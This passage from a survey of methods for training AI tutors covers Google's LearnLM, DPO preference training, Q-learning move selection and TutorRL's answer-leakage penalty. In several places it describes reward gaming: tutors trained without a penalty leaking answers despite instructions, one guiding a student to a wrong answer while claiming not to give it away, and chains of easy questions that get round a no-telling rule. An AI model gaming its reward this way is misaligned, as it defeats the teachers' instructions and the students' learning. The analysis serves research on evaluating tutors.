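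Developers most often asked for a model that reliably follows their system instructions when leading a student through an exercise, even if the student tries to talk it into giving the answer or changing the subject.

Separate fine-tuned models were also expensive to maintain and soon out of date, a problem already seen with LearnLM-Tutor. Its fourth version was far ahead of its base model, PaLM 2, on many measures. The fifth differed mainly in using Gemini 1.0 as its base, and its lead over a prompted Gemini 1.0 was much smaller because the better general model already matched most of what the teaching data had added.

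The new plan partly reverses the old one. Jurenka and colleagues had turned to fine-tuning because they found good teaching too subtle to describe in a prompt, but Google was now asking teachers and developers to do that. Training can still help by teaching the model what a short instruction, such as to guide the student without giving the answer, requires over a long conversation, so the teacher doesn't have to list every case. But the quality of the tutoring then depends on the teacher's instruction, and a model trained to follow instructions will also follow bad ones.

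### Pedagogical instruction following

The LearnLM team calls its method pedagogical instruction following. Gemini already gave system instructions priority over what a user says later. These instructions can be a single sentence that makes the model a writing coach, a rule such as moving to the next topic after three correct answers, or several paragraphs describing a whole lesson. Some parts are hard constraints, such as not revealing the answer, and others are soft, such as using a motivating tone. Such instructions are difficult to train on because a program can't easily check most of what a teacher asks for, the way it can check a word limit.

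Training starts with supervised fine-tuning. Every example conversation opens with a different system instruction, which describes the teaching that the conversation actually contains. Suppose the student working on Julie's problem has just guessed 12. If the instruction forbids stating results, the tutor's next turn might ask what twice 12 is. If the instruction is to show the step after a wrong answer, the next turn might say that Julie read 24 pages. The conversation up to that point is identical, so the model can predict the right turn only by using the instruction. In symbols, training raises

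log p( T | I, h ),

where T is the tutor's next turn, I is the instruction and h is the conversation so far. The objective for SocraticLM had the same form. But there, the instruction always called for the same kind of teaching, so the model learned only that kind.

The formula also explains why training on vague instructions backfires. If both of these conversations had opened by telling the model to be a helpful tutor, the instruction would contain no information about which turn comes next. Then p(T | I, h) would equal p(T | h), and the model could predict the turn equally well without the instruction. The LearnLM team reports that models trained on general or vague instructions do learn to ignore them. Such a model would presumably follow precise instructions less closely too.

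The team then applies reinforcement learning from human feedback, again starting each conversation with a different teaching instruction. Raters label the model's replies by how well they follow the instruction, and these labels train a reward model that guides the reinforcement learning. The reward is in effect a function r(I, h, y) of the instruction I, the conversation h and the reply y. Telling the student that Julie read 24 pages can therefore score high under one instruction and low under another.

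According to the LearnLM team, fine-tuning improved instruction following somewhat and reinforcement learning improved it much more. They say this is because raters' preferences capture fine distinctions in how a model interprets an instruction over a long conversation. This is plausible, since supervised fine-tuning includes no bad replies to compare with the good ones. But the team gives no figures for either stage, so nobody outside Google can tell how large the difference was.

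Jurenka and colleagues had faced the problem that several teaching moves may be equally sound at the same moment. Asking raters about adherence avoids this problem, because it is easier to judge whether a reply follows a written instruction than whether it is the best way to teach. However, the reward doesn't depend on whether anyone learns. Raters also still label single turns, so they can miss a benefit that comes later.

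### Mixing the teaching data into Gemini's training

Google had trained LearnLM-Tutor on teaching data after its base model finished ordinary post-training. For LearnLM, which started from Gemini 1.5 Pro, the team mixed teaching data into each stage of Gemini's post-training: the supervised examples, the data for the reward model, and the prompts for reinforcement learning. The team calls this co-training.

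Co-training is meant to prevent catastrophic forgetting. A model trained only on tutoring gets no correction when its reasoning or factual accuracy starts to slip. If ordinary tasks stay in the mixture, a change that hurts performance on them raises the training loss or lowers the reward, so training counteracts it.

The system instructions are meant to solve a different problem, which is that Gemini's ordinary data train it to answer questions while tutoring data train it to hold answers back. Without a way to tell the two situations apart, the model would have to compromise between these behaviors, so the instruction specifies which one the developer wants. SocraticLM used separate prompts for teaching and solving for the same purpose, on a smaller scale.

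Liu and colleagues found that mixing solved problems with the dialogues left SocraticLM much worse at mathematics than training on the two in sequence. This is probably weak evidence against Google's approach, because SocraticLM had about ten dialogues for every solved problem and trained only a small set of added parameters, while Gemini's post-training covers a huge range of ordinary tasks. But the LearnLM team reports no general test scores for LearnLM to compare with Gemini 1.5 Pro's, so the claim that co-training prevents forgetting rests on reasoning rather than published measurements.

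Because the tutoring is tied to an instruction, this method also doesn't train Gemini to tutor by default. A student who pastes Julie's problem into an ordinary chat should still get 42. A teacher, a developer or Google itself has to ask for the tutoring. Google's own product for this is Guided Learning, which leads students through a topic with step-by-step questions. In November 2026, Google announced that it was bringing the feature to every Google Classroom in the world (Rojas, 2026, *Google rolls out Guided Learning AI tool to schools worldwide*).

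### The expert evaluation of LearnLM

To test the new model, the LearnLM team wrote 49 scenarios across the main school subjects. Each specifies a learner's goal, personality and opening message, and a system instruction for the tutor. In one, a student in a beginners' Python course pastes in a function that should count vowels, consonants, capitals and lowercase letters, but it counts capital vowels and punctuation marks as consonants. The student wants a quick fix, gives minimal answers and never shows work. Under the system instruction, the tutor must guide the student without giving away code and keep its replies short. The instruction also includes two threats to fire the tutor if it fails.

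Experts with tutoring experience played the learners. Each acted out a scenario with LearnLM and with one competing model, in random order and without knowing which was which. Each conversation lasted at least ten turns, and both models received the same system instruction. About three experts from a separate group then reviewed each pair of transcripts. The team collected 2,360 conversations and 10,192 assessments. Its report gives inconsistent participant counts, listing both 186 and 168 role-players and both 248 and 228 reviewers.

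| Model | Reviewers' average preference for LearnLM over it | Average words per turn |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +31% | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +11% | 179 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | +13% | 130 |
| LearnLM | – | 174 |

The percentages are reviewers' average positions on a seven-point scale, not win rates. The scale runs from one tutor being much better, through no difference, to the other being much better. If 100% means that every reviewer called LearnLM much better, then "slightly better" is at 33%. On that reading, the average reviewer found LearnLM slightly better than GPT-4o, and the average preference over the other two models was about a third of the way from no difference to slightly better. Strong preferences in opposite directions could also cancel out in these averages.

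The comparison with Gemini 1.5 Pro matters most because LearnLM started from that model. The LearnLM team attributes the 13% directly to adding teaching data. That is fair if nothing else in the post-training changed between the September version of Gemini and the November version of LearnLM, but the team doesn't say whether anything did. Reviewers rated LearnLM highest in every category of the rubric, with its largest leads in active learning, curiosity, and helping students think about their own thinking.

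LearnLM's advantage over Gemini 1.5 Pro was smaller in a trial on medical topics. Medical students acted out 50 new scenarios, and nine physicians who teach reviewed the conversations. The physicians preferred LearnLM's teaching by 6.1% on the same kind of scale. In both studies, the people playing the learners had no clear preference between the two models.

The role-players' explanations of their preferences help explain what the training changed. In a sample of 203 explanations, people who preferred LearnLM were more likely to mention that it stayed on topic, challenged them, or made them work for the answer. People who preferred another model were more likely to mention clarity, the amount of information, or the style of conversation. One found LearnLM "too reticent" about giving answers to a student who clearly needed them, a case that an instruction to withhold answers doesn't cover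 unless it also specifies when to give them.

LearnLM's replies were also about a third longer than Gemini 1.5 Pro's, although LearnLM-Tutor's had been shorter than the prompted Gemini 1.0's. Human tutors' replies averaged 72 words in the lessons Perczel and colleagues recorded. The LearnLM team found no clear relation between the length of a model's replies and its perceived quality. But its reviewers were experts reading finished transcripts, and they can skim a long reply more easily than a struggling student can.

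The evaluation doesn't fully match the aim of the training. The method lets teachers define good teaching, but Google still needed its own definition to measure progress. Google's *Evidence-Based Exemplar* (2025), a one-page summary of how it developed LearnLM, describes two goals, following teaching instructions and adhering to principles of learning science. These goals can conflict. In one of the medical scenarios, the tutor is told to repeat key information several times, even if this seems redundant, but the rubric rewards avoiding unnecessary repetition, so a tutor that obeys the teacher may lose points.

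### Gemini 2.5 and the arena for learning

LearnLM was available to developers as an experimental model, but Google's larger aim was to improve Gemini itself. Google added some of the teaching data to Gemini 2.0 in December 2024. At its 2025 I/O conference, it announced that it was building LearnLM into Gemini 2.5 (*Learn in newer, deeper ways with Gemini*). The LearnLM team tested Gemini 2.5 Pro that May (*Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning*, 2025).

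The arena again used 49 scenarios with system instructions. This time 189 educators role-played learners with two of five models in turn, producing 1,333 pairs of conversations, which 206 experts reviewed. Each model had its own conversation, so the reviewers could see where its teaching led, whereas in most public chatbot rankings both models receive the same message at every turn. Excluding ties, the reviewers preferred Gemini 2.5 Pro in 73.2% of its comparisons, which is a win rate, unlike the percentages for LearnLM.

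The team also ran a mathematics test from Khan Academy, in which a tutor has to accept students' correct answers and notice their wrong ones.

| Model | Reviewers judged Gemini 2.5 Pro the better tutor | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | 93.1% | 80.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 71.3% | 89.7% | 80.7% |
| OpenAI o3 | 74.2% | 87.5% | 77.1% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 61.0% | 85.5% | 72.0% |
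| GPT-4o | 81.8% | 87.7% | 66.3% |

Reviewers rated ChatGPT-4o closest to Gemini and above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, yet it noticed clearly fewer wrong answers than Claude. The arena covered many subjects and the Khan Academy test only mathematics, so the two rankings need not agree. Still, an early version of SocraticLM showed a similar mismatch, pleasing annotators while missing most wrong answers. Experts' preferences appear to depend more on how a tutor conducts a conversation than on whether it has understood the student's mistake. On the Khan Academy test, all five models were better at accepting correct answers than at noticing wrong ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro also judged the test, replacing the original GPT-4 Turbo, so its narrow overall lead should be treated with some caution.

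Gemini also beat the two OpenAI models called 4o at very different rates. It won 82% of the time against GPT-4o, a version from August 2024, but only 61% of the time against ChatGPT-4o, the newer version then running in the ChatGPT app. The arena results don't show what OpenAI had changed, but updates to a general assistant can evidently make a large difference to how experts rate its teaching. This makes it harder to attribute a model's rank to any one part of its training.

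Google's own publicity credits LearnLM with making Gemini 2.5 Pro the world's leading model for learning (Chachcha, 2025, *Gemini for Education now has significantly higher limits to 2.5 Pro*). The arena results can't support that claim, because the arena didn't include a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro trained without the teaching data. Gemini 2.5 Pro was stronger than its predecessors in many other ways, so it might have ranked first without LearnLM. The 13% preference over Gemini 1.5 Pro remains better evidence for the effect of the training, though it is much less impressive than 73.2%.

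The LearnLM team acknowledges that the arena evaluates single sessions, not learning over weeks or months, and that its scenarios cover only some situations. The team calls for randomized trials to find out whether better ratings mean better learning. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a later randomized trial in UK classrooms, in which Google took part with the education company Eedi.

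The published evidence also may not apply to newer Gemini models. Google Cloud's page about LearnLM cites the arena results for Gemini 2.5, and Google has released newer models since that evaluation. Each new Gemini has different post-training, and the share of teaching data in it may have changed.

### What Google has not disclosed

The LearnLM team doesn't report how many teaching conversations it used, who wrote them, what share of Gemini's post-training mixture those conversations make up, or how often its raters agreed. It also publishes no experiment that removes one training component at a time, as Liu and colleagues did for SocraticLM. Readers therefore have to trust Google on its most useful advice for other developers, which is to avoid vague instructions and to add reinforcement learning. Outside researchers can test the finished models, as Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues did with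 a simulated student, but they can't repeat the training.

Google also ran all of these evaluations itself. It wrote the scenarios and the rubric, recruited the experts, and chose the versions and settings of its competitors' models. In the arena, for example, it capped Claude's reasoning at 2,000 tokens to keep the replies fast, while Gemini and o3 ran on their default settings. The team took precautions, including hiding the models' identities and using outside experts, and it published its questions and several full scenarios. Gemini's familiarity with this kind of test is therefore a bigger concern than deliberate bias. By December 2024, the team was already building both its evaluations and its data into Gemini's development. A model developed with a particular kind of test in mind tends to do well on it, and the competing models had no such preparation.

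## Preference training that scores single tutor turns

Several academic groups have used pairs of better and worse replies to train small open models as tutors. Unlike Google, they described their methods in detail. They mostly use direct preference optimization (DPO), which runs on modest hardware.

### How DPO learns from a pair

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the usual aim of RLHF, which is to raise the reward of a model's replies without letting the model drift too far from a fixed earlier version, the reference model. They show that the best model for a given reward r satisfies

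r(x, y) = β log [ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ] + β log Z(x).

Here x is the conversation so far and y is a reply. π is the probability that the model assigns to the reply, and π₀ is the probability that the reference model assigns to it. The number β sets how strongly training holds the model near the reference. Z(x) depends only on the conversation, so it cancels when one subtracts the reward of one reply from that of another. Ped-RM's training loss was based on such a difference. Substituting the expression above for the reward gives DPO's loss for a preferred reply y₁ and a rejected reply y₂:

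−log σ( β log [ π(y₁ | x) / π₀(y₁ | x) ] − β log [ π(y₂ | x) / π₀(y₂ | x) ] ).

In the pair for Julie's problem that follows the guess of 12, the preferred reply asks what twice as many pages comes to, and the rejected one states that it is 24. Before training, the model and the reference are identical, so both ratios are 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss is −log σ(0), or about 0.69. If training then makes the question three times as likely and the statement a third as likely, the value inside σ rises to 0.22 with β at 0.1, and the loss falls to 0.59. With β at 0.5, the same change lowers the loss to 0.29. A larger β therefore lets a smaller change reach the same loss, which keeps the model closer to the reference.

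The loss measures how far the model has moved from the reference model, not which reply is now more likely. If the reference model was 100 times as likely to state 24 as to ask the question, the trained model in this example is still about 11 times as likely to state it. This is a good reason to start with a model that already tutors reasonably well.

### Learning to choose as GPT-4 would

In 2024, Sonkar and colleagues applied DPO and two related methods to tutoring. GPT-4 wrote 1,738 conversations about biology, in which the tutor had to fill in three labels before each reply: how good the student's answer was, what action to take, and whether the current subproblem was finished. Sonkar and colleagues fine-tuned a tutor on 600 of these conversations. For another 600, they compared its replies with GPT-4's. Whenever any label differed, they marked GPT-4's reply as preferred and the fine-tuned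 tutor's as rejected.

Choosing GPT-4's reply over the fine-tuned tutor's is an easy way to get preference pairs, but nobody checked which reply taught better. In the paper's example, the preference is sensible because the fine-tuned tutor gives the answer away while GPT-4 asks the student to try again. The same rule would also select GPT-4's reply when GPT-4 had misjudged the student.

Two related methods are identity preference optimization (IPO) and Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO). IPO trains the model toward a fixed gap between the replies, so that training doesn't keep pushing them apart. KTO needs only single replies marked good or bad. The table gives each model's accuracy in choosing among the three labels, with the F1 score in brackets. F1 combines how often the model is right when it uses a label with how many of the cases deserving that label it finds.

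| Model | SFT only | DPO | IPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% (0.51) | 77% (0.57) | 74% (0.54) | 75% (0.54) |
| Mistral 7B | 65% (0.47) | 74% (0.52) | 71% (0.50) | 72% (0.51) |
| Zephyr 7B | 23% (0.26) | 73% (0.55) | 72% (0.52) | 75% (0.56) |

All three methods beat SFT on every model. Zephyr's gain of 50 points mostly reflects how badly its fine-tuning went, so the gains of 6 to 13 points for the other two models are more informative. Even these somewhat overstate the advantage of preference training, because the preference-trained models learned from a second set of 600 conversations that the SFT models never saw. The differences among the three methods are small and depend on β. When Sonkar and colleagues tuned β separately for each method, KTO scored slightly higher than DPO.

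These scores also cover only the labels, so a model can correctly choose to give a hint and then write a useless one. Preference training added less in the perplexity comparison, which is based on the text of the reply. For a student's first mistake, untrained Llama had practically no preference, with a perplexity of 2.02 for a hint and 2.04 for a full solution. SFT changed these to 1.77 and 2.44, and DPO to 1.70 and 2.45, so nearly all of the shift toward hints came from SFT. Sonkar and colleagues describe the further effect of preference training as dramatic, but their figures for Llama don't support that.

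Their most interesting result is that the accuracy of the Llama model with SFT alone fell from 75% to 60% by the eighth round of conversation, while the preference-trained versions stayed at around 75%. But the earlier tutor turns in the test conversations came from GPT-4, so the model was always continuing a stronger tutor's lesson.

The study is now mainly of historical interest. It showed that training on preference pairs could improve on imitation alone, but it defined good teaching as agreement with GPT-4.

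### Predicting the student's next answer

In *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025) tried to base preferences on how well a reply helps the student. They used MathDial and collected four candidate replies for each tutor turn. One was the human tutor's own. GPT-4o wrote another, with instructions describing good teaching, and two small Llama models wrote the others with only a generic tutoring prompt. The smallest model was included mainly to supply bad examples.

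Each candidate received two scores. The first, y, is the probability that the student's next answer will be correct. It comes from LLMKT, a language model that estimates from the conversation how well the student knows the skills the tutor's question requires. Given one turn where the student answered correctly and one where the student didn't, LLMKT assigns the higher probability to the correct one 76% of the time. Scarlatos and colleagues call this highly accurate, which overstates the result because guessing would achieve 50%.

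The second score, r, is GPT-4o's overall rating of the reply, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Before giving it, GPT-4o checks whether the reply is accurate, helps the student progress, identifies the error, offers a useful hint, withholds the final answer and encourages the student. The combined score is

s = λy + (1 − λ)r,

with λ normally at 0.5. Two candidates form a pair if their scores differ by more than 0.1, since smaller differences are mostly noise.

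Scarlatos and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to imitate 3,080 of GPT-4o's replies, then trained it with DPO on 9,662 preference pairs. They compared it with other tutors on 3,101 turns from MathDial's test set.

| Tutor | Predicted chance of a correct next answer | GPT-4o's rating (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Human tutor in MathDial | 0.45 | 6.97 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.49 | 9.40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 0.43 | 7.20 |
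| Llama after SFT on human tutors' replies | 0.47 | 4.73 |
| Llama after SFT on GPT-4o's replies | 0.47 | 8.93 |
| The same model after DPO | 0.65 | 9.37 |

DPO raised the predicted chance of a correct answer by 18 percentage points without lowering the rating. Imitating tutors had barely changed that prediction, whichever tutor the model copied, and prompting GPT-4o to elicit correct answers had little effect either. So the preference pairs clearly taught the model something new, but it is less clear that the model teaches better, because LLMKT and GPT-4o supplied both the training signal and the test scores. GPT-3.5 also simulated the students in MathDial, so the 0.65 is one language model's prediction of how another would answer.

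In one example from the paper, a student is told that Chloe buys strawberries at $50 a dozen and sells them at $30 for half a dozen. The student works out that she gets $60 for each dozen but calls this her profit, forgetting to subtract the $50 she paid.

The human tutor points out that the $60 isn't profit because the strawberries cost Chloe money, and tells the student to try again. This reply scores 0.33 for the next answer and 4 out of 10 for teaching. GPT-4o's reply works out the profit on half a dozen and asks for the total. It scores 0.59 and 10. The DPO model's reply says the first step is to find the cost of half a dozen and asks what $50 divided by 2 is. It scores 0.84 and 10.

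Scarlatos and colleagues praise this reply for setting a simpler task that later steps require. But the student needed just one more subtraction to find the profit on a dozen, and only the human tutor's reply identifies the mistake. The DPO model's question asks for a division and supplies the numbers, so a student could answer it correctly and still believe that Chloe makes $60 profit on every dozen.

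Scarlatos and colleagues say that most of the model's questions require more than simple arithmetic. They give the example of asking how long it takes to download 200 GB at 2 GB per minute, where the student has to work out which operation to use. They also acknowledge that the model sometimes ignores the progress in a partly correct answer and pursues an irrelevant error.

Two university students also compared replies at 50 points in ten dialogues. On average they ranked the DPO model's replies as the most likely to lead to a correct answer, and rated its teaching at 8.55, against 8.07 for GPT-4o and 7.36 for the human tutors. These differences were statistically significant, but the two raters hardly agreed on the rankings, with a correlation of 0.06, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. LLMKT's rankings agreed with theirs about as poorly (0.08). If people can't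 agree on which reply will help a student answer correctly, there is little basis for trusting a model's prediction. Scarlatos and colleagues name the absence of real students as their most significant limitation.

### What a single turn leaves out

The strawberry example is a mild case of a general problem. If training scored replies only by the student's next answer, Julie's tutor could score very well by announcing 42 and asking the student to repeat it. Scarlatos and colleagues avoid this by also using GPT-4o's rating, which penalizes giving the answer away, while the prediction of success favors easier questions. Consistent with this, giving the prediction more weight in their experiments with λ generally raised the chance of a correct answer and lowered the rating, although a small weight on the prediction improved the rating too.

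A tutor can also get around a rule against telling by asking a series of easy questions. If the tutor asks for 12 times 2, then 12 plus 24, then 120 minus 36, and then half of 84, the student may answer every question correctly without ever deciding what to do next. Each of the tutor's replies would look fine on its own, and only someone reading the whole conversation would see that the tutor had done all the planning.

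Like SFT examples, the preference pairs come from conversations that the model being trained didn't produce. When the model later teaches, it may ask a confusing question and cause a misunderstanding that no human tutor in MathDial had to repair. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues raise this objection to earlier preference training for tutors, and instead train on whole dialogues with a live simulated student.

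Bonino, Sanmartino and colleagues found failures of this kind in their 2024 paper *EULER*. They had a 3.8-billion-parameter model write five replies to each student message, had GPT-4o pick the best and the worst, and trained the model on those pairs with DPO. The best version scored at least 0.99 out of 1 on single replies in all three test sets. In longer conversations, however, it drifted off topic and continued past the point where it should have stopped. For example, after a student correctly explained how Einstein's work contributed to the discovery of quasars, it asked another question about the same thing. Bonino and colleagues attribute both faults to training on single turns, which is plausible because deciding that a lesson is finished requires some idea of its goal.

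Scoring the final outcome has its own drawbacks. According to the survey *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), frequent rewards are easy to learn from but easy to game, while delayed outcomes are closer to real learning but noisy and dependent on the simulated student. If a ten-turn conversation ends in failure, the result alone doesn't show which turn was at fault.

### Planning moves with a student state

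In *Efficient RL for optimizing conversation level outcomes with an LLM-based tutor*, Nam, Gottesman and colleagues (2025) make long-term planning manageable by reducing it to choosing what kind of move the tutor should make. They train a small separate policy to make that choice and leave the language model unchanged.

At each turn, Claude 3 Sonnet answers a list of questions about the conversation, such as whether the student is frustrated, has gone off topic or has written an equation. These answers, a few counts and the output of two classifiers make up the 25 numbers that represent the student's state. The policy then picks one of four moves: instruct, encourage, bring the student back to the problem, or ask a question. Claude writes the reply, guided by that move and five examples of it. A designer can see which move the policy chose, and the policy can be trained without a GPU.

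To learn which moves pay off, the policy estimates Q(s, a), the future reward to expect after making move a in state s. Training adjusts each estimate toward

R + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where R is the reward the student's next reply earns, s′ is the state after that reply, and the maximum is over the four possible next moves a′. A correct solution earns 1, and failing to reach one within 20 turns costs 1. All other turns earn 0. The second term passes credit back from a later success to the moves that prepared it, which single-turn scoring can't do. With γ at 0.9, a solution three turns further on is worth 0.73 now, so the policy still has a reason to prefer quick success.

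Nam and colleagues trained a policy on 3,000 dialogues that Claude wrote, all about one problem on average speed. They used conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimated value of moves that are rare in the data, because the policy can't try them during training. They also looked for states where a different move seemed more promising than the usual one, and had Claude continue the conversation from there. This added 2,500 dialogues and raised the share of successful dialogues in the data from 75% to 83%.

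On the speed problem, a simulated student succeeded substantially more often with the resulting tutor than with a prompted Claude, over 300 conversations with each. The tutor also did better than a policy that imitated the moves in the same data, which is some evidence that planning ahead helped. The advantage over Claude disappeared on seven new problems from GSM8K, where the student succeeded in 27.4% of conversations with the trained tutor and 26.9% with the prompted one.

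The state may leave out too much. It records that the student made a mistake, but not which one. A student who thinks Julie read 12 pages today and one who thinks she read 6 could have the same state, even though the second has probably halved instead of doubled. Claude still has the whole conversation as input when it writes the reply, but the policy has already chosen the move by then.

A later version for a 2025 workshop, *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Multi-turn Student Outcomes with LLM Tutors*, reports a 50% improvement over prompting on GSM8K, again with simulated students. This is far better than the first version's result on problems from that dataset.

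It is unclear how much of such an improvement comes from teaching. In the first version, the prompted tutor was told not to give the solution, but the prompt that turned the policy's moves into replies had no such rule. Nam and colleagues counted how often the student succeeded but not how often the tutor leaked the answer. The best tutor on the new problems, which reached 36.2%, was a policy that imitated only the 2,500 added dialogues. It was not one of the two tutors they set out to compare. On the two problems where it did especially well, it instructed the student far more often than the tutor trained with Q-learning did, and Nam and colleagues concede that this may be poor teaching.

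## TutorRL: a penalty for giving away the answer

Nam and colleagues planned ahead by choosing the kind of move and did not change the language model. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues, who presented their work at the EMNLP conference in November 2025, trained the model on whole conversations and subtracted a penalty from its reward when it gave away too much of the answer. The method later became known as TutorRL, after *TutorRL-7B*, the version they released on Hugging Face under the account eth-nlped. One training run costs about $400 in rented computing.

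### A lesson with a simulated student

The tutor starts as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general assistant with 7 billion parameters. The student is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which stays fixed throughout training. They work on problems from Big-Math, a large collection that includes how often this same Llama model solves each problem. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues kept problems with a single numerical answer that the Llama model solved between 1% and 60% of the time, so the student usually needs help but has some chance of success. Working alone, the student solves 25% of these problems on average and the tutor solves 66%. Unlike SocraticLM, the tutor doesn't receive the answer, so it may well be wrong on about a third of the problems.

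The student starts about half of the conversations by presenting an attempt, and the tutor starts the rest. The student is prompted to cooperate with the tutor because a test will follow, and the tutor is prompted never to reveal the answer. The conversation ends when the tutor closes it or after 16 turns. The student model then writes eight complete solutions to the problem with the conversation still in its context. The solve rate is the share of these solutions that reach the correct numerical answer.

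A Qwen model with 14 billion parameters judges the conversation four times, twice under each of two sets of instructions. Under the leakage instructions, it must reject a tutor that gives the answer at the start, reveals all the key steps in one message, or walks through the solution without involving the student. The tutor may still confirm sound reasoning, correct mistakes, and explain a point in more detail when the student is stuck. The helpfulness instructions are mostly about style and rule out long messages, a tutor who does most of the talking, unnatural dialogue, incomplete messages, and any switch out of English. A conversation passes only if the model accepts it all four times.

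The judge doesn't see the correct answer, and neither set of instructions covers whether the tutor's mathematics is right, so only the solve rate can penalize a tutor for teaching a mistake.

### The reward

The reward for a whole conversation is

solve rate, if every reading accepts it,

solve rate − λ, if any reading rejects it,

where λ (lambda) is a number the developer chooses.

Suppose the tutor holds two conversations about Julie's book. In the first, it works through the problem and gives the answer, 42, and the student then gets it right in 90% of attempts. In the second, it asks guiding questions, and the student gets it right in 50%. Without a penalty, the rewards are 0.9 and 0.5, so training makes the tutor more likely to give away the answer. A penalty of λ = 0.3 lowers the first reward to 0.6, which is still higher than the second. The second conversation gets the higher reward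 only when λ exceeds 0.4, the difference between the two solve rates.

The break-even value of λ varies by problem. It is tiny when guiding the student works nearly as well as telling them the answer, and close to 1 when guidance rarely works. Because two solve rates can't differ by more than 1, setting λ above 1 gives every accepted conversation a higher reward than every rejected one, however little the accepted conversation helped the student.

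A conversation that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues print as an example of good guidance, from the tutor they trained with λ at 0.75, suggests that this can go wrong. In the problem, someone presses a calculator's square-root key by mistake and gets 9, and the student must find what the squaring key would have given. The number entered was 81, so the answer is 81², or 6,561. The tutor gets the student to work out that 9² is 81, states that 81 is the correct answer, adds that "we're not giving the answer away", and praises the student for repeating that answer.

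If the judge accepts a conversation like this and all eight of the student's subsequent solutions give 81 as the answer, the conversation earns 0. Telling the student the correct answer, 6,561, could earn up to 0.25 with λ at 0.75, but at most −0.5 with λ at 1.5. With a strong penalty, guiding a student to a wrong answer therefore earns more than stating the right one.

### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

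Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) needs several attempts at the same task, so the tutor holds eight separate conversations about each problem. Each conversation gets an advantage,

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards,

where r is its own reward. Comparing conversations only within a problem allows for difficulty. A solve rate of 0.4 is excellent if the other conversations about that problem reached 0.1, and poor if they reached 0.8.

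Suppose that four of the eight conversations about Julie's book leak, with a solve rate of 0.9, and four guide, with 0.5.

| λ | Reward for leaking | Reward for guiding | Advantage of leaking | Advantage of guiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | −1 | +1 |
| 1.5 | −0.6 | 0.5 | −1 | +1 |

Dividing by the standard deviation puts every group on the same scale, so the result for this group depends only on whether λ is above or below 0.4. Raising λ from 0.5 to 1.5, for example, changes nothing. In groups with more varied rewards, a larger λ widens the gap between accepted and rejected conversations, so differences in solve rate among the accepted ones have less effect.

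Training then raises the probability of what the tutor wrote in conversations with a positive advantage and lowers it in the others. It skips the student's words. For each token (a word or part of a word), let s be its probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that held the conversation. Training raises the average of

min( s·A, clip(s, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A ),

where clip keeps s between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With A at 1 and ε at 0.2, there is nothing more to gain once a token has become 20% more likely, so a single lucky group can't change the model much. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PEARL*, write out a close relative of this formula, with one ratio for the whole conversation instead of one for each token. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues make two updates per batch of 16 problems, and then the changed tutor holds new conversations. One run makes about 300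 updates and gets through only a fifth of the 10,000 training problems.

All of the tutor's tokens in a conversation get the same advantage. If the tutor asks a good question and later states the answer, training may make both less likely. Such errors should average out over thousands of conversations, but they slow learning. The solve rate is also noisy because it is estimated from eight attempts, and a student whose true rate is 50% will often solve three or five. When all the conversations are about equally good, dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies these chance differences.

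The penalty also has no effect when the judge rejects all eight conversations about a problem, because λ lowers every reward equally and disappears when the mean is subtracted. Training then favors the conversations with the highest solve rates, which may be the ones that leaked most. In a variant that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues call "hard", every rejected conversation instead gets a reward of exactly −λ, whatever the student's solve rate. If all eight are rejected, their rewards are equal and training favors none of them, though small extra rewards for form, such as 0.1 for ending before the turn limit, can still create differences.

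### The trade-off between solving and leaking

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained the tutor with six values of λ and tested each version on 500 new problems with the same student. A model from another family, Gemma 3 27B, checked for leaked answers, so that a tutor couldn't do well by exploiting quirks of the training judge. The table also gives the average score from Ped-RM, MathTutorBench's reward model for teaching quality, which wasn't used in training.

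| Tutor | Solve-rate gain (points) | Leak rate | Ped-RM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (before training) | 11.3 | 29.3% | −0.2 |
| TutorRL, λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% | −2.8 |
| TutorRL, λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% | 2.7 |
| TutorRL, λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% | 3.9 |
| TutorRL, λ = 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% | 3.2 |
| TutorRL, λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% | 3.6 |
| TutorRL, λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% | 4.4 |
| TutorRL, hard, λ = 1.0 | 12.6 | 5.3% | 4.2 |
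| TutorRL, hard, no solve-rate term | 7.6 | 3.4% | 3.9 |
| SFT on accepted conversations | 8.9 | 36.0% | −0.3 |
| Multi-turn DPO | 16.4 | 35.6% | 0.2 |
| SocraticLM (Qwen version) | 15.9 | 40.4% | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o | 33.1 | 35.2% | 1.5 |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash | 4.3 | 0.9% | 6.8 |

With no penalty, training tripled the leak rate, even though the tutor's prompt still forbade revealing the answer. The student's solve rate rose from about 25% to about 61%, close to the tutor's own rate of 66%, roughly as expected if the student mostly copied the tutor's solutions.

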